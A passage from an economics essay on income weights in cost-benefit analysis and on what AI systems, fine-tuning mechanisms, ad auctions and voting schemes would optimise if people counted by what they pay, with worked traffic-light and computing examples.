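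Agencies can limit the weights, as Acland does. FEMA's 2024 guidance treats everyone below the fifth percentile of income as if they were at the fifth percentile. Hahn and Muller say this kind of fix seems arbitrary, and they don't endorse weighting. But they think that if agencies do use weights, there is a strong case for applying them to costs as well as benefits.

### Correcting for income twice

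Analysts make a different error when they apply weights to a price that is already an average. Suppose bus passengers with half the median income would each pay £6 to save an hour, and the national average is £10. With the UK government's weight of 2.46 for that income, the hour should count as about £14.80. If the analyst multiplies the average by the weight instead, it counts as £24.60. Using the average already raises the passengers' £6 to £10, so adding the weight corrects for their low income twice.

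The product of the hidden and explicit weights is (*M* / *m*)^(ε + η). If ε is 0.7 and η is 1.3, someone at half the median income gets a combined weight of 4, compared with 2.46 from the explicit weight alone. At a quarter of the median, the combined weight is 16 instead of about 6.

Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023. They advised that before the UK Department for Transport used weights, it might have to re-estimate its values of commuting and leisure time to find what travellers themselves would pay. In the 2026 research for the department, the consultancy Systra and the University of Leeds recommend valuing each income group's benefits at that group's own willingness to pay, subtracting its costs, and only then applying the weight.

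The order matters even for a scheme that leaves its passengers no better off. If bus passengers save an hour worth £6 to them and their fares rise by £6, their net gain is zero whatever weight is applied. If the hour is given the average value instead, they appear to gain £4, and weighting raises that to almost £10.

Uniform values for health conflict with income weights in the same way. The one consistent way to combine them is to assume that a lower risk of death adds equally to everyone's wellbeing. What a person on the median income would pay for it is then already the correctly weighted value for everybody, so analysts can use that value for lives and weight only the money. With a weight of 4 on Ann's dollars, her $700 heater costs the equivalent of $2,800, far more than the $1,050 benefit, so the rule fails the cost-benefit test, as it should.

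It is less clear whether the benefit is equal. When analysts weight people's own values, the result is the same for everyone only if ε equals η. With Hahn and Muller's figures of 0.7 for ε and 1.4 for η, the weighted value of safety is higher for a poor person than for a rich person. Yet in the simple model they take from Kaplow, ε should be larger than η, because a richer person has a more enjoyable life to lose and each dollar matters less to them. The rich person's safety would then be worth more even after weighting. A uniform value falls between these two results.

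In its own trial of weights, the transport department estimated weighted values of time for each type of transport from what travellers would pay and what they earn. An hour of commuting came to £10.85 by car and £4.79 by bus, compared with the uniform £11.28. Suppose a bus lane saves bus commuters 2,000 hours but adds 1,500 hours to car commuters' journeys. The net gain of about £5,600 at the uniform value becomes a net loss of about £6,700 at the weighted values, even though the weights are supposed to help people on low incomes.

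One explanation is that bus commuters would pay so little to save time that the uniform value had been helping them more than the official weights do. But the estimates may be wrong. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues report that the national study behind the estimates could not fully separate the effect of income from that of the type of transport. Some of the lowest values were for bus passengers, even though buses are generally the least comfortable way to travel and people should be keen to shorten the journey. The 2026 researchers also doubt that the survey's income data are reliable for such small groups. The trial is therefore weak evidence against bus lanes.

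Weights had the expected effect when the benefit was money. They raised the benefit-cost ratio of a hypothetical cut in bus fares from 2.5 to 4.1, because a uniform value of time does not correct the value of a pound saved on fares.

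## What would an AI system optimise if people counted by what they pay?

An AI system that counted people by what they pay would weight them as conventional cost-benefit analysis does. If utility is logarithmic in income, a user on $200,000 a year would count ten times as much as a user on $20,000. How much this hurts the poorer user depends on whether giving the richer user what they want takes anything away from the poorer one.

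Imagine a service with 100 users. Ninety of them live on $20,000 a year, as Ann does, and ten live on $200,000, as Bob does.

### When each buyer has their own assistant

Suppose each user pays for a personal AI assistant that follows that user's instructions. Bob can afford a better model and more hours of its work than Ann can, just as he can afford a better car, but his money gives him no say over Ann's assistant. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that when AI systems hardly affect anyone except their users, little is lost if people run separate systems for their own goals instead of agreeing on a shared one.

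Even here, income affects which features exist, because users share the cost of developing them. A developer may build a tax planner for people like Bob and skip a tool that people like Ann need just as much. But the developer doesn't have to choose between the two, and will build both if each would earn back its cost.

### When computing power goes to the highest bidder

Now suppose the developer has a fixed amount of computing power and sells it at the price that makes demand equal supply. Bob's purchases then raise the price that Ann pays. If all 100 users spend the same share of their income on computing, the 90 poorer users, whose incomes total $1.8 million, get 47 per cent of it. The ten richer users, whose incomes total $2 million, get 53 per cent, so each of them gets ten times as much as each poorer user.

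In Weitzman's comparison of prices with equal rations, prices do better when need explains more of the difference in purchases than income does. Needs for computing vary enormously, and someone who simulates proteins may need thousands of times as much as someone who asks for recipes. High prices also give companies a reason to build more data centres, and a user whose task can wait may be able to run it when demand is low. Ann still loses from the richer users' bids, but she gets some computing power and can use it for whatever matters most to her.

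### When everyone has to live with one default

Some choices can't be divided up like this. Suppose the 100 users live in a town where an AI system times the traffic lights, and the lights need a single default. Putting buses first would add 0.01 to the utility of each of the 90 poorer users, while putting cars first would do the same for each of the ten richer ones. With logarithmic utility, each person would pay just under 1 per cent of their income for their preferred default.

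| Default | Who gains | Total gain in utility | Each would pay | Total they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses first | 90 users on $20,000 | 0.9 | $199 | about $17,900 |
| Cars first | 10 users on $200,000 | 0.1 | $1,990 | about $19,900 |

A system that maximised total willingness to pay would put cars first and give the 90 bus passengers nothing, although putting buses first would do nine times as much good. If these had been two optional features that cost $10,000 each, a developer could have built both.

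Starting with bus priority as the default wouldn't help the passengers. They would want about $18,100 in total to give it up, which is still less than the drivers would pay for car priority. Putting cars first therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Each driver could pay $1,809, which is less than the $1,990 car priority is worth to them, and every passenger would then get the $201 they need to be no worse off. But the AI system only uses these sums to choose a default and doesn't transfer any money.

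The ten drivers count for as much as 100 bus passengers, so the system would favour them over any smaller number of passengers. The effect is far stronger when the income gap is larger. A service with users worldwide may have one who lives on $500 a year and another who lives on $500,000. With an eta of 1.3, a gain to the richer user counts for 1,000^1.3, or nearly 8,000, times as much as an equal gain to the poorer one. The figure would still be 1,000 if eta were 1, and it would be about 31,600 if eta were 1.5.

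### Serving the operator or everyone affected

The traffic lights differ from the personal assistants because what the lights do for one person affects others who haven't agreed to it, which economists call an externality. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses externalities to distinguish two goals for AI: direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on other people, and social alignment, where it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

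In one example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network for longer. He learns that it is making politics much more polarised, but he carries on. The model is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned.

If the developer weights people only by what customers actually pay, people who are affected but buy nothing have no weight. If the developer uses what everyone affected would pay, the bus passengers are included, but each has a tenth of a driver's weight.

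A developer can include everyone's interests and still weight them by money, because deciding whose interests to include doesn't settle how much each person's interests should count. Korinek and Balwit point out that when the model of welfare treats each person's utility as proportional to their consumption, maximising total utility means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it.

Korinek and Balwit doubt that society could ever agree on a complete ranking of outcomes. In practice, they would ask an AI system to respect the rankings people generally agree on, such as that saving lives is good, and would leave the remaining conflicts to governance. That is a sensible minimum, but it helps little with the traffic lights, where a tenth of the town disagrees with the rest.

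### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Researchers who want an AI system to add up many people's preferences often cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system's preferences do too. It also assumes that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities,

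*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where the weights stay the same whatever the outcome.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If every weight is 1, putting buses first scores 0.9 and putting cars first scores 0.1. If each person's weight is their income, buses score 18,000 and cars score 20,000. Both sets of weights meet all of Harsanyi's conditions, because the unanimity condition applies only when everyone agrees. Someone who accepts the theorem can therefore still choose payment weights.

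Equal weights don't mean much either without a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which is the problem Robbins raised. If we multiplied all of Ann's utilities by ten and divided her weight by ten, the system would behave exactly as before.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, by imagining someone choosing between outcomes with an equal chance of being any of the people affected. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) first derives a weighted sum, as Harsanyi did, and then needs a further step to make the weights equal. It also mentions that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which prompted several later authors to publish their own proofs.

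People with different beliefs may not even agree to fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that they can all expect to do better if the AI system they share gradually gives more priority to whoever predicts its observations more accurately. This works like settling a bet, which both sides accept because both expect to win. Somebody still has to choose the starting weights.

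### An automated economy that follows prices

The closest thing to an explicit proposal for a payment-weighted target comes from McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, which imagines an economy where machines do all the production and all the management. McAllester takes the economy's goal to be consumption weighted by market price,

*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + …,

where each *x* is the amount of a good that reaches consumers, and *p* is the price at which they would buy exactly that amount. Goods that only other producers use, such as engines that go into cars, have a price of zero in this sum. A production plan counts as optimal if no small change to it would raise the total at current prices.

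McAllester then applies a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. A plan is optimal in this sense exactly when someone could assign prices to the engines and other intermediate goods so that every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. A central AI planner and a crowd of profit-seeking AI agents would therefore aim at essentially the same plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that competitive markets can sometimes reach a result with exponentially less computation than a central planner needs, so crowds of agents may also be easier to run.

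McAllester compares buying things to voting on what the economy should produce, but concedes that rich people have more "voting power" and that poor people's needs are more pressing and perhaps deserve more weight. McAllester suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everybody had the same basic income, then sets fairness aside to do the mathematics.

Even with fairness set aside, the goal of maximising what people will pay isn't neutral between them. Suppose the economy has spare capacity to make either $500 worth of something that people like Bob buy or $400 worth of something that people like Ann buy. An AI system with that goal would choose the first. If a dollar matters ten times as much to Ann as to Bob, the second would do eight times as much good.

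Full automation would make these weights more important, because nobody could earn a wage by producing things. What people could buy would depend on what they owned and what others gave them. A person with neither would have no votes, however productive the machines became. McAllester's model doesn't include where consumers' income comes from, so it can't show how unequal the votes would be.

McAllester also asks whether an automated system that pursued this goal might go wrong as the economy changed. The system is supposed to hold prices fixed while it compares small changes in production. If it instead tried to maximise what people spend on salt, for example, it could succeed by making salt scarce, since most people would pay a much higher price rather than go without.

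### Why charge people for influence?

Letting people have a say for free also has problems. Suppose all 100 residents of the town live on $20,000. Putting buses first would add 0.001 to the utility of each of 90 people, while putting cars first would add 0.05 to the utility of each of the other ten, who drive patients to hospital. A vote would favour the buses by 90 to 10, even though putting cars first would do more than five times as much good. Willingness to pay gives the better answer here, because payments show how much people care as well as which side they are on. The drivers would offer about $9,750 in total and the bus passengers about $1,800.

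If a developer asks people how much they care, they can exaggerate without penalty. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, observe that people who rate things online may give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. People whose ratings train an AI model have the same temptation. Park and colleagues propose charges that make it in each rater's interest to be honest.

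Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, work out charges of this kind for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a language model to particular users. They have in mind departments of one company, or hospitals in one city, that share a model but want slightly different things from it. Each group reports how many members it has, along with a reward model that scores every possible reply by how much the members would like it. The provider then trains the language model to maximise

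(size of group 1 × its expected reward) + (size of group 2 × its expected reward) + … − drift,

where drift is a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

If the provider doesn't charge for this, groups do better by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that likes every reply at least a little, but likes some more than others, can always gain by understating how much it likes its least favourite reply, whatever the other groups report.

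The proposed solution is to charge each group for the loss its presence causes the other groups. The provider works out how well the others would have done, after subtracting the drift, if it had trained the model without this group. It then subtracts how well they actually do and charges the group the difference. A group that doesn't change the model pays nothing. The rule adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory.

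Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama 2 7B, a small language model, with one group that wanted harmless replies and another that wanted funny ones. A group could get a model more to its liking by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. But this also raised its charge, and in every case the group was best off telling the truth.

### What happens when a dollar matters less to one group

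The weights in this objective are numbers of people, not amounts of money. If we apply the objective to the traffic lights, ignore drift and give each person a reward of 1 for their preferred default, buses win by 90 to 10. The passengers then pay a total of 10, equal to the drivers' loss, and the drivers pay nothing.

Income matters because of the charges. Sun and colleagues assume quasi-linear utility, so a group's utility is its reward minus its payment, and a dollar matters equally to all groups. Suppose instead that a reward of 1 is worth $1 to each bus passenger, but a dollar matters only a tenth as much to each driver as to each passenger.

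If the drivers truthfully report that there are ten of them, they lose and pay nothing. If they claim to be 100, cars win by 100 to 90, and the drivers must pay the $90 that the passengers lose, which is $9 each. A dollar matters so little to them that paying $9 lowers each driver's utility by only 0.9, while car priority raises it by 1, so they are better off lying.

The algebra shows why. Write *w* for a group's true size, *v* for each member's expected reward, *p* for the group's payment and λ for how much a dollar matters to its members. The group's utility is then

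*wv* − λ*p* = λ × [(*w* / λ)*v* − *p*].

The expression in brackets is the utility of a group with *w* / λ members to whom a dollar matters the normal amount. Under the charges, that imaginary group would do best by reporting honestly, so the real group does best by pretending to be that group. Ten drivers for whom λ is 0.1 will claim to be 100. The provider therefore ends up optimising a payment-weighted target, even though it intended to count people equally.

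The drivers' $90 is exactly what the passengers have lost, but it goes to the provider, and the passengers get nothing.

A provider that could check the size of each group would rule out this lie, although richer groups could still exaggerate their scores. It is fairly reasonable to assume that a dollar matters equally to every department of one company, but not to everyone served by a public model. The method is also hard to adapt to other ideas of fairness, because its charges depend on the objective being a sum. Sun and colleagues note that the charges don't work for a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

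### When advertisers do the bidding

In some proposals, the people who pay aren't the users. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, designed an auction in which advertisers pay to influence what a language model writes. If a user asks how to learn an instrument online, the reply might recommend one company's lessons and another company's app. The auction aims to maximise

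(total expected reward to advertisers) − τ × (distance from a reference model).

The user makes no bid. Their interests count only through the second term, on the assumption that the reference model gives useful replies. The platform chooses τ, and the choice matters a lot. Relative to the reference model, the odds of a reply worth *r* to advertisers over one worth nothing to them rise by a factor of *e*^(*r*/τ). If *r* is 2, the factor is about 7 when τ is 1 and about 55 when τ is 0.5.

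Other designs auction smaller pieces of a reply. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) describes an earlier proposal by Dütting and colleagues, in which advertisers compete to influence each token (a word or part of a word) as the model generates it. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), advertisers bid on each segment of a reply, under rules meant to balance ad income against the quality of the answer.

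Advertisers bid according to the profit they expect, so they will usually pay more to reach people who have more to spend. Auctions like these would therefore favour richer users, as willingness to pay does, but would serve those users only as far as this helps advertisers sell to them.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers and will be clearly labelled and separate from them. Advertisers do compete in auctions, but for sponsored placements, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that picks the ads runs separately from the one that writes the replies.

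### What revenue leaves out

Advertising can still affect what a company chooses to build. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argued that even ads outside the replies would reward a company for keeping people in the product longer, when the most useful conversation may be short. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Outsiders can't easily check either company's stated policy against its decisions.

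A developer that did let revenue guide it would be following a poor measure of wellbeing. Willingness to pay is already a poor measure of wellbeing, and revenue is a poor measure of willingness to pay, partly because subscriptions often have a flat price. ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, launched in the United States at $8 a month, or $96 a year. With logarithmic utility, Ann will subscribe if the plan adds at least 0.0048 to her utility, while a tenth of that is enough for Bob. But if Ann would pay up to $100 a year and Bob up to $1,000, each still brings in $96. A flat price therefore narrows the gap between how much rich and poor subscribers count, but someone who would pay at most $90 doesn't count at all.

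Revenue also depends on who is close to joining or leaving. An improvement worth $50 a year to each of a million loyal subscribers earns the company nothing extra unless it raises its price or attracts new customers. An improvement worth $2 to someone about to cancel may save the company the full $96 in revenue. Revenue leaves out the consumer's surplus, as do the grocer's takings from Marshall's tea buyer.

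If people counted by what they pay, most people who use ChatGPT for free would count only through what advertisers pay to reach them, if they counted at all. At the end of August 2026, ads were earning OpenAI money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than $1 a year per user, or about a hundredth of the price of a year's Go subscription. Ad revenue per user varied widely, because only people on the Free and Go plans see ads (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026) and OpenAI was selling ads in only some countries. By late October it was selling them in 89 countries, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

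OpenAI also earns money from businesses that buy access for their staff and from software developers who pay by usage. The person typing is often not the customer in these cases. An employer may want shorter conversations or closer monitoring than its employees do, and only the employer can cancel the contract.

Developers usually train their models on ratings pooled from many people, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. This amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking, so a rater's income doesn't affect how much their ratings count. Revenue is more likely to matter earlier, when a company decides which products to build, which languages to support and whose complaints to address first.

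Unlike better measures of what people want, revenue pays for the service. OpenAI says advertising supports the free tier, and many of that tier's users could afford little or nothing. If Bob's subscription helps pay for Ann's free account, she may be better off than with a developer that counted them both equally and ran out of money.

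## Could a payment-weighted AI target be corrected?

A developer could keep using what people will pay as evidence of how much they care, but try to remove the effect of income. It could instead measure how much they care without using money, or just count the people on each side. The shared traffic lights are a useful test of these methods because total willingness to pay favoured ten richer drivers over 90 poorer bus passengers who had nine times as much to gain.

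### Dividing each bid by income

The most direct correction is a distributional weight. If eta is 1, the system divides each bid by the bidder's income. A passenger's $199 and a driver's $1,990 both become about 0.01, so buses win by 0.9 to 0.1, which matches the gains in utility. Because the unweighted totals were close, dividing by income raised to any exponent above about 0.05 would also have made buses win. The exponent matters much more for a service with users worldwide, whose incomes may differ a thousandfold.

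The developer has to know people's incomes, and people have a reason to hide them. If nine of the ten drivers claimed to earn $20,000, cars would win again. If the developer guessed incomes from spending instead, a driver could split $1,000 of spending across ten accounts, so that he looked like ten poor people rather than one rich one and each of his dollars counted ten times as much. The weights also need a cap, or a few users with almost no recorded income could decide everything, as in Hahn and Muller's dictator paradox.

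### Equal credits that nobody can sell

The developer could measure preferences in credits instead of money, giving every user 100 credits to divide among the decisions that affect them. If everyone puts ten credits on the traffic lights, buses win by 900 credits to 100. Nobody has to report an income, and Bob's wealth gives him no advantage.

That is true only if people can't sell their credits. If the drivers bought 41 passengers' credits, they would win by 510 to 490. Even if they paid each seller $201, the full cost of losing bus priority, each driver would spend only $824 to get something worth $1,990. The other 49 passengers would get nothing. The price would probably be much lower, because each passenger could reason that one person's credits won't change the result.

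Credits also measure only how much a person wants one thing relative to the others on the list. In the version of the town where everyone has the same income, ten people drive patients to hospital and so care fifty times as much about the lights as the other 90 do. If the lights are the only decision, everyone spends all their credits on them and buses win by 9,000 to 1,000. If the list also includes library opening hours, which the bus passengers care about far more, they will move most of their credits there and the hospital drivers can win. Giving everyone the same budget amounts to assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake in the list as a whole.

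Whoever writes the list therefore has a lot of power. In *Voting-like mechanisms which address size of preferences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor describes how an organiser could split what one group wants into many small questions and bundle what another group wants into a few large ones. The contributor compares this to the war-game tactic of getting opponents to waste their strength on unimportant targets.

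### Quadratic voting, with money and with credits

If every vote costs the same, a voter does best to put everything into the one decision where a vote is worth most to them. Quadratic voting removes this incentive by making *v* votes on a question cost *v*², so that the first vote costs 1, the second another 3 and the third another 5. Suppose winning is worth *P* dollars to someone who thinks each vote raises the chance of winning by *q*. They will choose *v* to maximise

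*qPv* − *v*²,

which gives *v* = *qP* / 2. Someone who would pay ten times as much therefore buys ten times as many votes. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, point out that only a quadratic price has this property, because it makes the cost of one more vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought.

When people buy votes with money, the method reproduces the payment-weighted target. If each vote seems to raise the chance of winning by one percentage point, each passenger buys about one vote for $1 and each driver buys about ten votes for $100. Cars win by 100 votes to 90. If the organiser shared the $1,090 equally among the 100 users, each passenger would gain $9.90 after paying for their vote, but would need $201 to make up for losing bus priority. The method does better when tastes are unrelated to income. If half of the rich and half of the poor wanted each default, the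 extra votes of the rich would largely cancel out.

With equal credits instead of dollars, wealth drops out. The number of votes for an option is then

√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …,

where each *c* is the number of credits that one supporter spends, as *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) sets out. If everyone spends 25 credits on the lights, buses win by 450 votes to 50. The hospital drivers can also win when they should. Suppose library hours matter 49 times as much to each bus passenger as the lights do, and people think a vote is equally likely to matter on either question. Each bus passenger then casts about 0.2 votes on the lights, and each driver casts ten. Cars win by 100 to 18.

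The square root creates a new way to cheat, because 100 credits buy ten votes from one account but 100 votes if spread across 100 accounts. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, warns that this weakness becomes acute when AI agents can create accounts cheaply. The survey also cites numerical examples in which quadratic voting resists bribery less well than ordinary voting. The square root gives a driver a reason to bribe a friend who has no interest in the lights, because the friend's first vote costs one credit while the driver's own tenth vote costs 19.

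In a small trial, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) had people vote on changes to an AI model that analyses political videos, such as giving more specific facts. Some groups used quadratic voting and others ranked the options, with either equal token budgets or a 20/80 split. Participants' average ratings of the four methods were close, ranging from 3.89 for quadratic voting with equal budgets to 4.17 for quadratic voting with unequal budgets. Participants' approval of a method is therefore weak evidence that it treats people equally.

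### Equal incomes first, then prices

The town could go further than McAllester's equal basic income and divide its total income equally, giving each of the 100 users $38,000. Each would then pay about $378 for their preferred default, and buses would win by about $34,000 to $3,800. Prices would work equally well for personal assistants and computing power, and people could show how much they cared about something by what they gave up for it.

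But it would take $162,000 a year from each driver, which no developer can do. Governments can't do it without discouraging work, because they can't see what each person is able to earn. Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* (2024) argues that the classical advice to redistribute first and then leave markets alone is incomplete because governments lack this information.

A developer can equalise only what it hands out itself. It could give every user the same number of computing hours and let them trade. Weitzman calls a similar arrangement, in which people can sell their ration tickets, a "white market", and notes that everyone prefers it to rations they can't sell. If Ann sells her hours to Bob, she needs the money more than the computing. But the people who need computing most may still not get more of it. And tradable votes on a shared default would bring back the problem of the 41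 passengers.

### What a high bid reveals

If incomes stay unequal, a developer that sells computing power has to decide what to infer from a high bid, because it can't see the reason for the bid. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) observe in an early draft of their work on redistribution that a poor person in desperate need and a rich person with hardly any need may offer the same amount.

In Weitzman's comparison of prices with equal rations, the variance in purchases due to income grows with the square of the price. Suppose need contributes 16 to the variance and income contributes 9, so need matters more and prices do better. If a shortage doubles the price of computing and needs stay the same, income's contribution rises to 36 and equal rations do better.

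More recent economists look for the best of all possible schemes instead of comparing only two, and they also count the revenue. Dworczak gives a precise result for a simple case in which people's willingness to pay is spread evenly between $0 and $1 and the seller shares all revenue equally among everyone. Let λ(*r*) be the average value to society of giving a dollar to someone who would pay *r*, on a scale where the average over everyone is 1.

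- If λ(*r*) is never above 2, the best scheme is to sell at a single price.
- If λ(*r*) is above 2 for some *r*, then for some production costs the best scheme includes rationing. People can pay a high price and be sure of getting the good, or pay a low price for a chance of getting it.

The 2 comes from working out the value of serving one more buyer. To sell to someone who would pay *r*, the seller has to cut the price for everyone who would pay more, a fraction 1 − *r* of the population. The seller gains *r* and loses 1 − *r*, a net 2*r* − 1. The price cut is worth λ(*s*) to society for each person who would pay some higher amount *s*. The total is

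*V*(*r*) = 2*r* − 1 + ∫ᵣ¹ λ(*s*) d*s*,

and its slope is 2 − λ(*r*). While λ(*r*) stays below 2, serving higher bidders is always worth more, and a single price does exactly that.

On this scale, a dollar is worth 1.10 to each of the 90 poorer users like Ann and 0.11 to each of the ten richer users like Bob. Neither figure is near 2, so if bids for computing were evenly spread, the developer should sell at one price and divide the revenue equally among users. Ann's figure is low because most users are like her, so dividing the revenue equally is a good way to help them. If there were ten people like Ann and 90 like Bob, her figure would be 5.3 and rationing might be better.

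Few companies give their revenue back to users. In Dworczak's general formula, the threshold is twice the value of a dollar in the seller's hands. If the money goes to shareholders as rich as Bob, the threshold falls from 2 to 0.22, and Ann's 1.10 is far above it. So the case for selling to the highest bidder depends heavily on who gets the money.

The best single price also depends on who buys. If the good costs 40 cents to produce and a dollar is worth 0.8 to the average buyer, Dworczak's formula gives a price of 50 cents. The extra 10 cents works as a tax on buyers who are better off than average, and everyone shares the proceeds. If the buyers were worse off than average, the best price would be below cost. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) similarly recommends charging buyers more than sellers receive when one side of the market is poorer, and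 giving the surplus to that side in equal payments.

The best scheme can include a free version of the good. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, consider a seller who can identify a group, such as people below some income, but can't give them cash. If a dollar is worth more in the group's hands than in the seller's, and everyone in the group wants the good, the lowest bidders in the group should get the lowest quality free, though perhaps only by lottery. Others in the group can buy better versions at reduced prices. If the seller could pay the group in cash, giving the good free to all of them would never be best. Akbarpour and colleagues also expect ordinary prices to be best in many and perhaps most markets, including markets for cheap everyday goods that people buy mainly because of their tastes.

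### One person, one vote, with paid extras

The simplest remedy is to give each person one vote on settings that everyone has to share, and to charge only for extras that affect nobody else. Buses then win by 90 votes to 10, and Bob can still buy a better personal assistant. The developer needs no income data, though it still has to stop people from voting through several accounts.

Counting each person equally still fails the hospital drivers, because it ignores how much people care. The developer could make an exception for hospital trips, but someone would have to decide which needs qualify. The line between shared settings and private extras can also be unclear. For instance, if drivers could pay for a green light, every purchase would delay a bus.

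Letting users buy extras can also make a free basic plan less effective at helping the poor, because people like Bob can take the free plan and pay for more. Kang and Watt (2026), in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*, work out when this matters. Suppose a dollar is worth 10 units of wellbeing to Ann and 1 to Bob, and the money for the plan could otherwise do 9.5 units of good per dollar. If users have to choose between the free plan and a paid one, the developer can make the free plan so basic that Bob prefers to pay. The subsidy then goes to people like Ann and does 10 units of good per dollar, so it is worth providing. If users can add extras to the free plan, Bob takes it too. The subsidy then does an average of 9.1 units of good per dollar, so the money would do more good elsewhere.

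This problem disappears if the people who want the most also have the greatest need, as Kang and Watt expect for disability care. The same might be true of a free plan for people who rely on an AI system to read or speak. When the people who want the most don't have the greatest need, preventing people from topping up means monitoring what they buy, which has drawbacks.

A developer with little competition could also charge richer users more. Suppose 30 users would pay at most $40 for an extra, another 30 would pay $80, and the ten richest would pay $500. If serving them costs nothing, the most profitable single price is $500, which excludes 60 of the 70. If the developer can instead charge the ten richest $500 and the other 60 a separate price, it can charge the 60 users $40, and no other price would earn more from them. Everyone then gets the extra, the middle group gains $1,200 in total,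 and the developer's revenue rises from $5,000 to $7,400.

*Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* shows that this pattern is general. Dividing buyers to help the poorer ones leads to higher prices for the rich and may raise the seller's profit. Helping poorer buyers can also conflict with maximising buyers' total gain. In the example, a different division could give buyers a total gain of $3,600, but at least $2,400 would go to the ten richest. A regulator could enforce the division that favours poorer buyers by checking the prices people pay, without knowing how the seller had grouped them.

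### Measuring who gains and who loses

Whichever method a developer chooses, outsiders may want to know whose interests the finished system serves. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to measure this. They estimate each person's preferences from that person's choices between pairs of options, then calculate how much better or worse off the system's decisions leave the person than random choices between the two options would.

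Getting the preferred default for the traffic lights is worth 0.01 to each person, so a coin toss is worth 0.005. The table shows each person's gain or loss compared with the coin toss.

| Rule | Each of 90 passengers | Each of 10 drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total utility (buses first) | +0.005 | −0.005 | +0.40 |
| Maximise total willingness to pay (cars first) | −0.005 | +0.005 | −0.40 |
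| Let a randomly chosen user decide | +0.004 | −0.004 | +0.32 |
| Maximise total utility, but harm nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary training on pooled ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) has much the same effect as letting a random person decide. If the training questions match those the system is later asked, people are on average as well off as if it picked a random rater for each question and copied that rater's choice.

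They tested these methods, except payment weights, on four sets of real choices: who should get a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which replies from a language model were better. For the language model replies, they used choices by 2,387 raters from a dataset covering five countries. Each rater had compared at least 20 pairs of replies.

Under every method except the one with a limit on harm, some of those raters were worse off than they would have been with random replies. A stricter limit protected them but lowered the average gain. Most of that drop came from including a small number of people with unusual preferences, which made things worse for everyone else. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what mattered and differed in how strongly they felt, so a random person's choice served the others fairly well.

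A limit on harm gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. It protects people because they object, whether they are rich or poor. In the table, it lets 10 drivers block a change that would help 90 passengers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also break down some effects by demographic group. A developer or auditor could do the same for income groups, or for free and paying users, to check whether the system consistently favours those who pay more. The calculation assumes that people's preferences depend additively on just 15 features of each reply. It also estimates how strongly people feel partly from how predictably they choose, so a careless rater may look like someone who doesn't care much. The results are therefore better evidence of which groups a system favours than of exactly how much each person gains.

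### Is this a job for governments?

Someone who accepts the argument for redistributing through taxes can object that an AI company shouldn't correct for income at all. A company that gave Ann's dollars ten times the weight of Bob's would be running its own redistribution policy without a government's access to tax records or accountability to voters. Bob could also move to a competitor that gave him full value for his money, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for Ann's free account. Even Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour say in their 2018 draft that they don't consider markets a better tool for redistribution than income tax. They offer their designs for cases where taxes fall short for political or practical reasons.

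Doligalski and colleagues show that income tax is enough on its own if three conditions hold. People's tastes must not affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them or how much society wants to help them, and must be unrelated to their ability to earn. If any of these conditions fails, changing the market can help. Suppose two people are equally poor, but one needs expensive treatment and has to cut back on it to afford food. An extra dollar is worth more to that person, but a tax office that looks only at income can't tell the two apart. Their purchases reveal the difference, so the government can do better by subsidising small amounts of treatment and taxing large ones.

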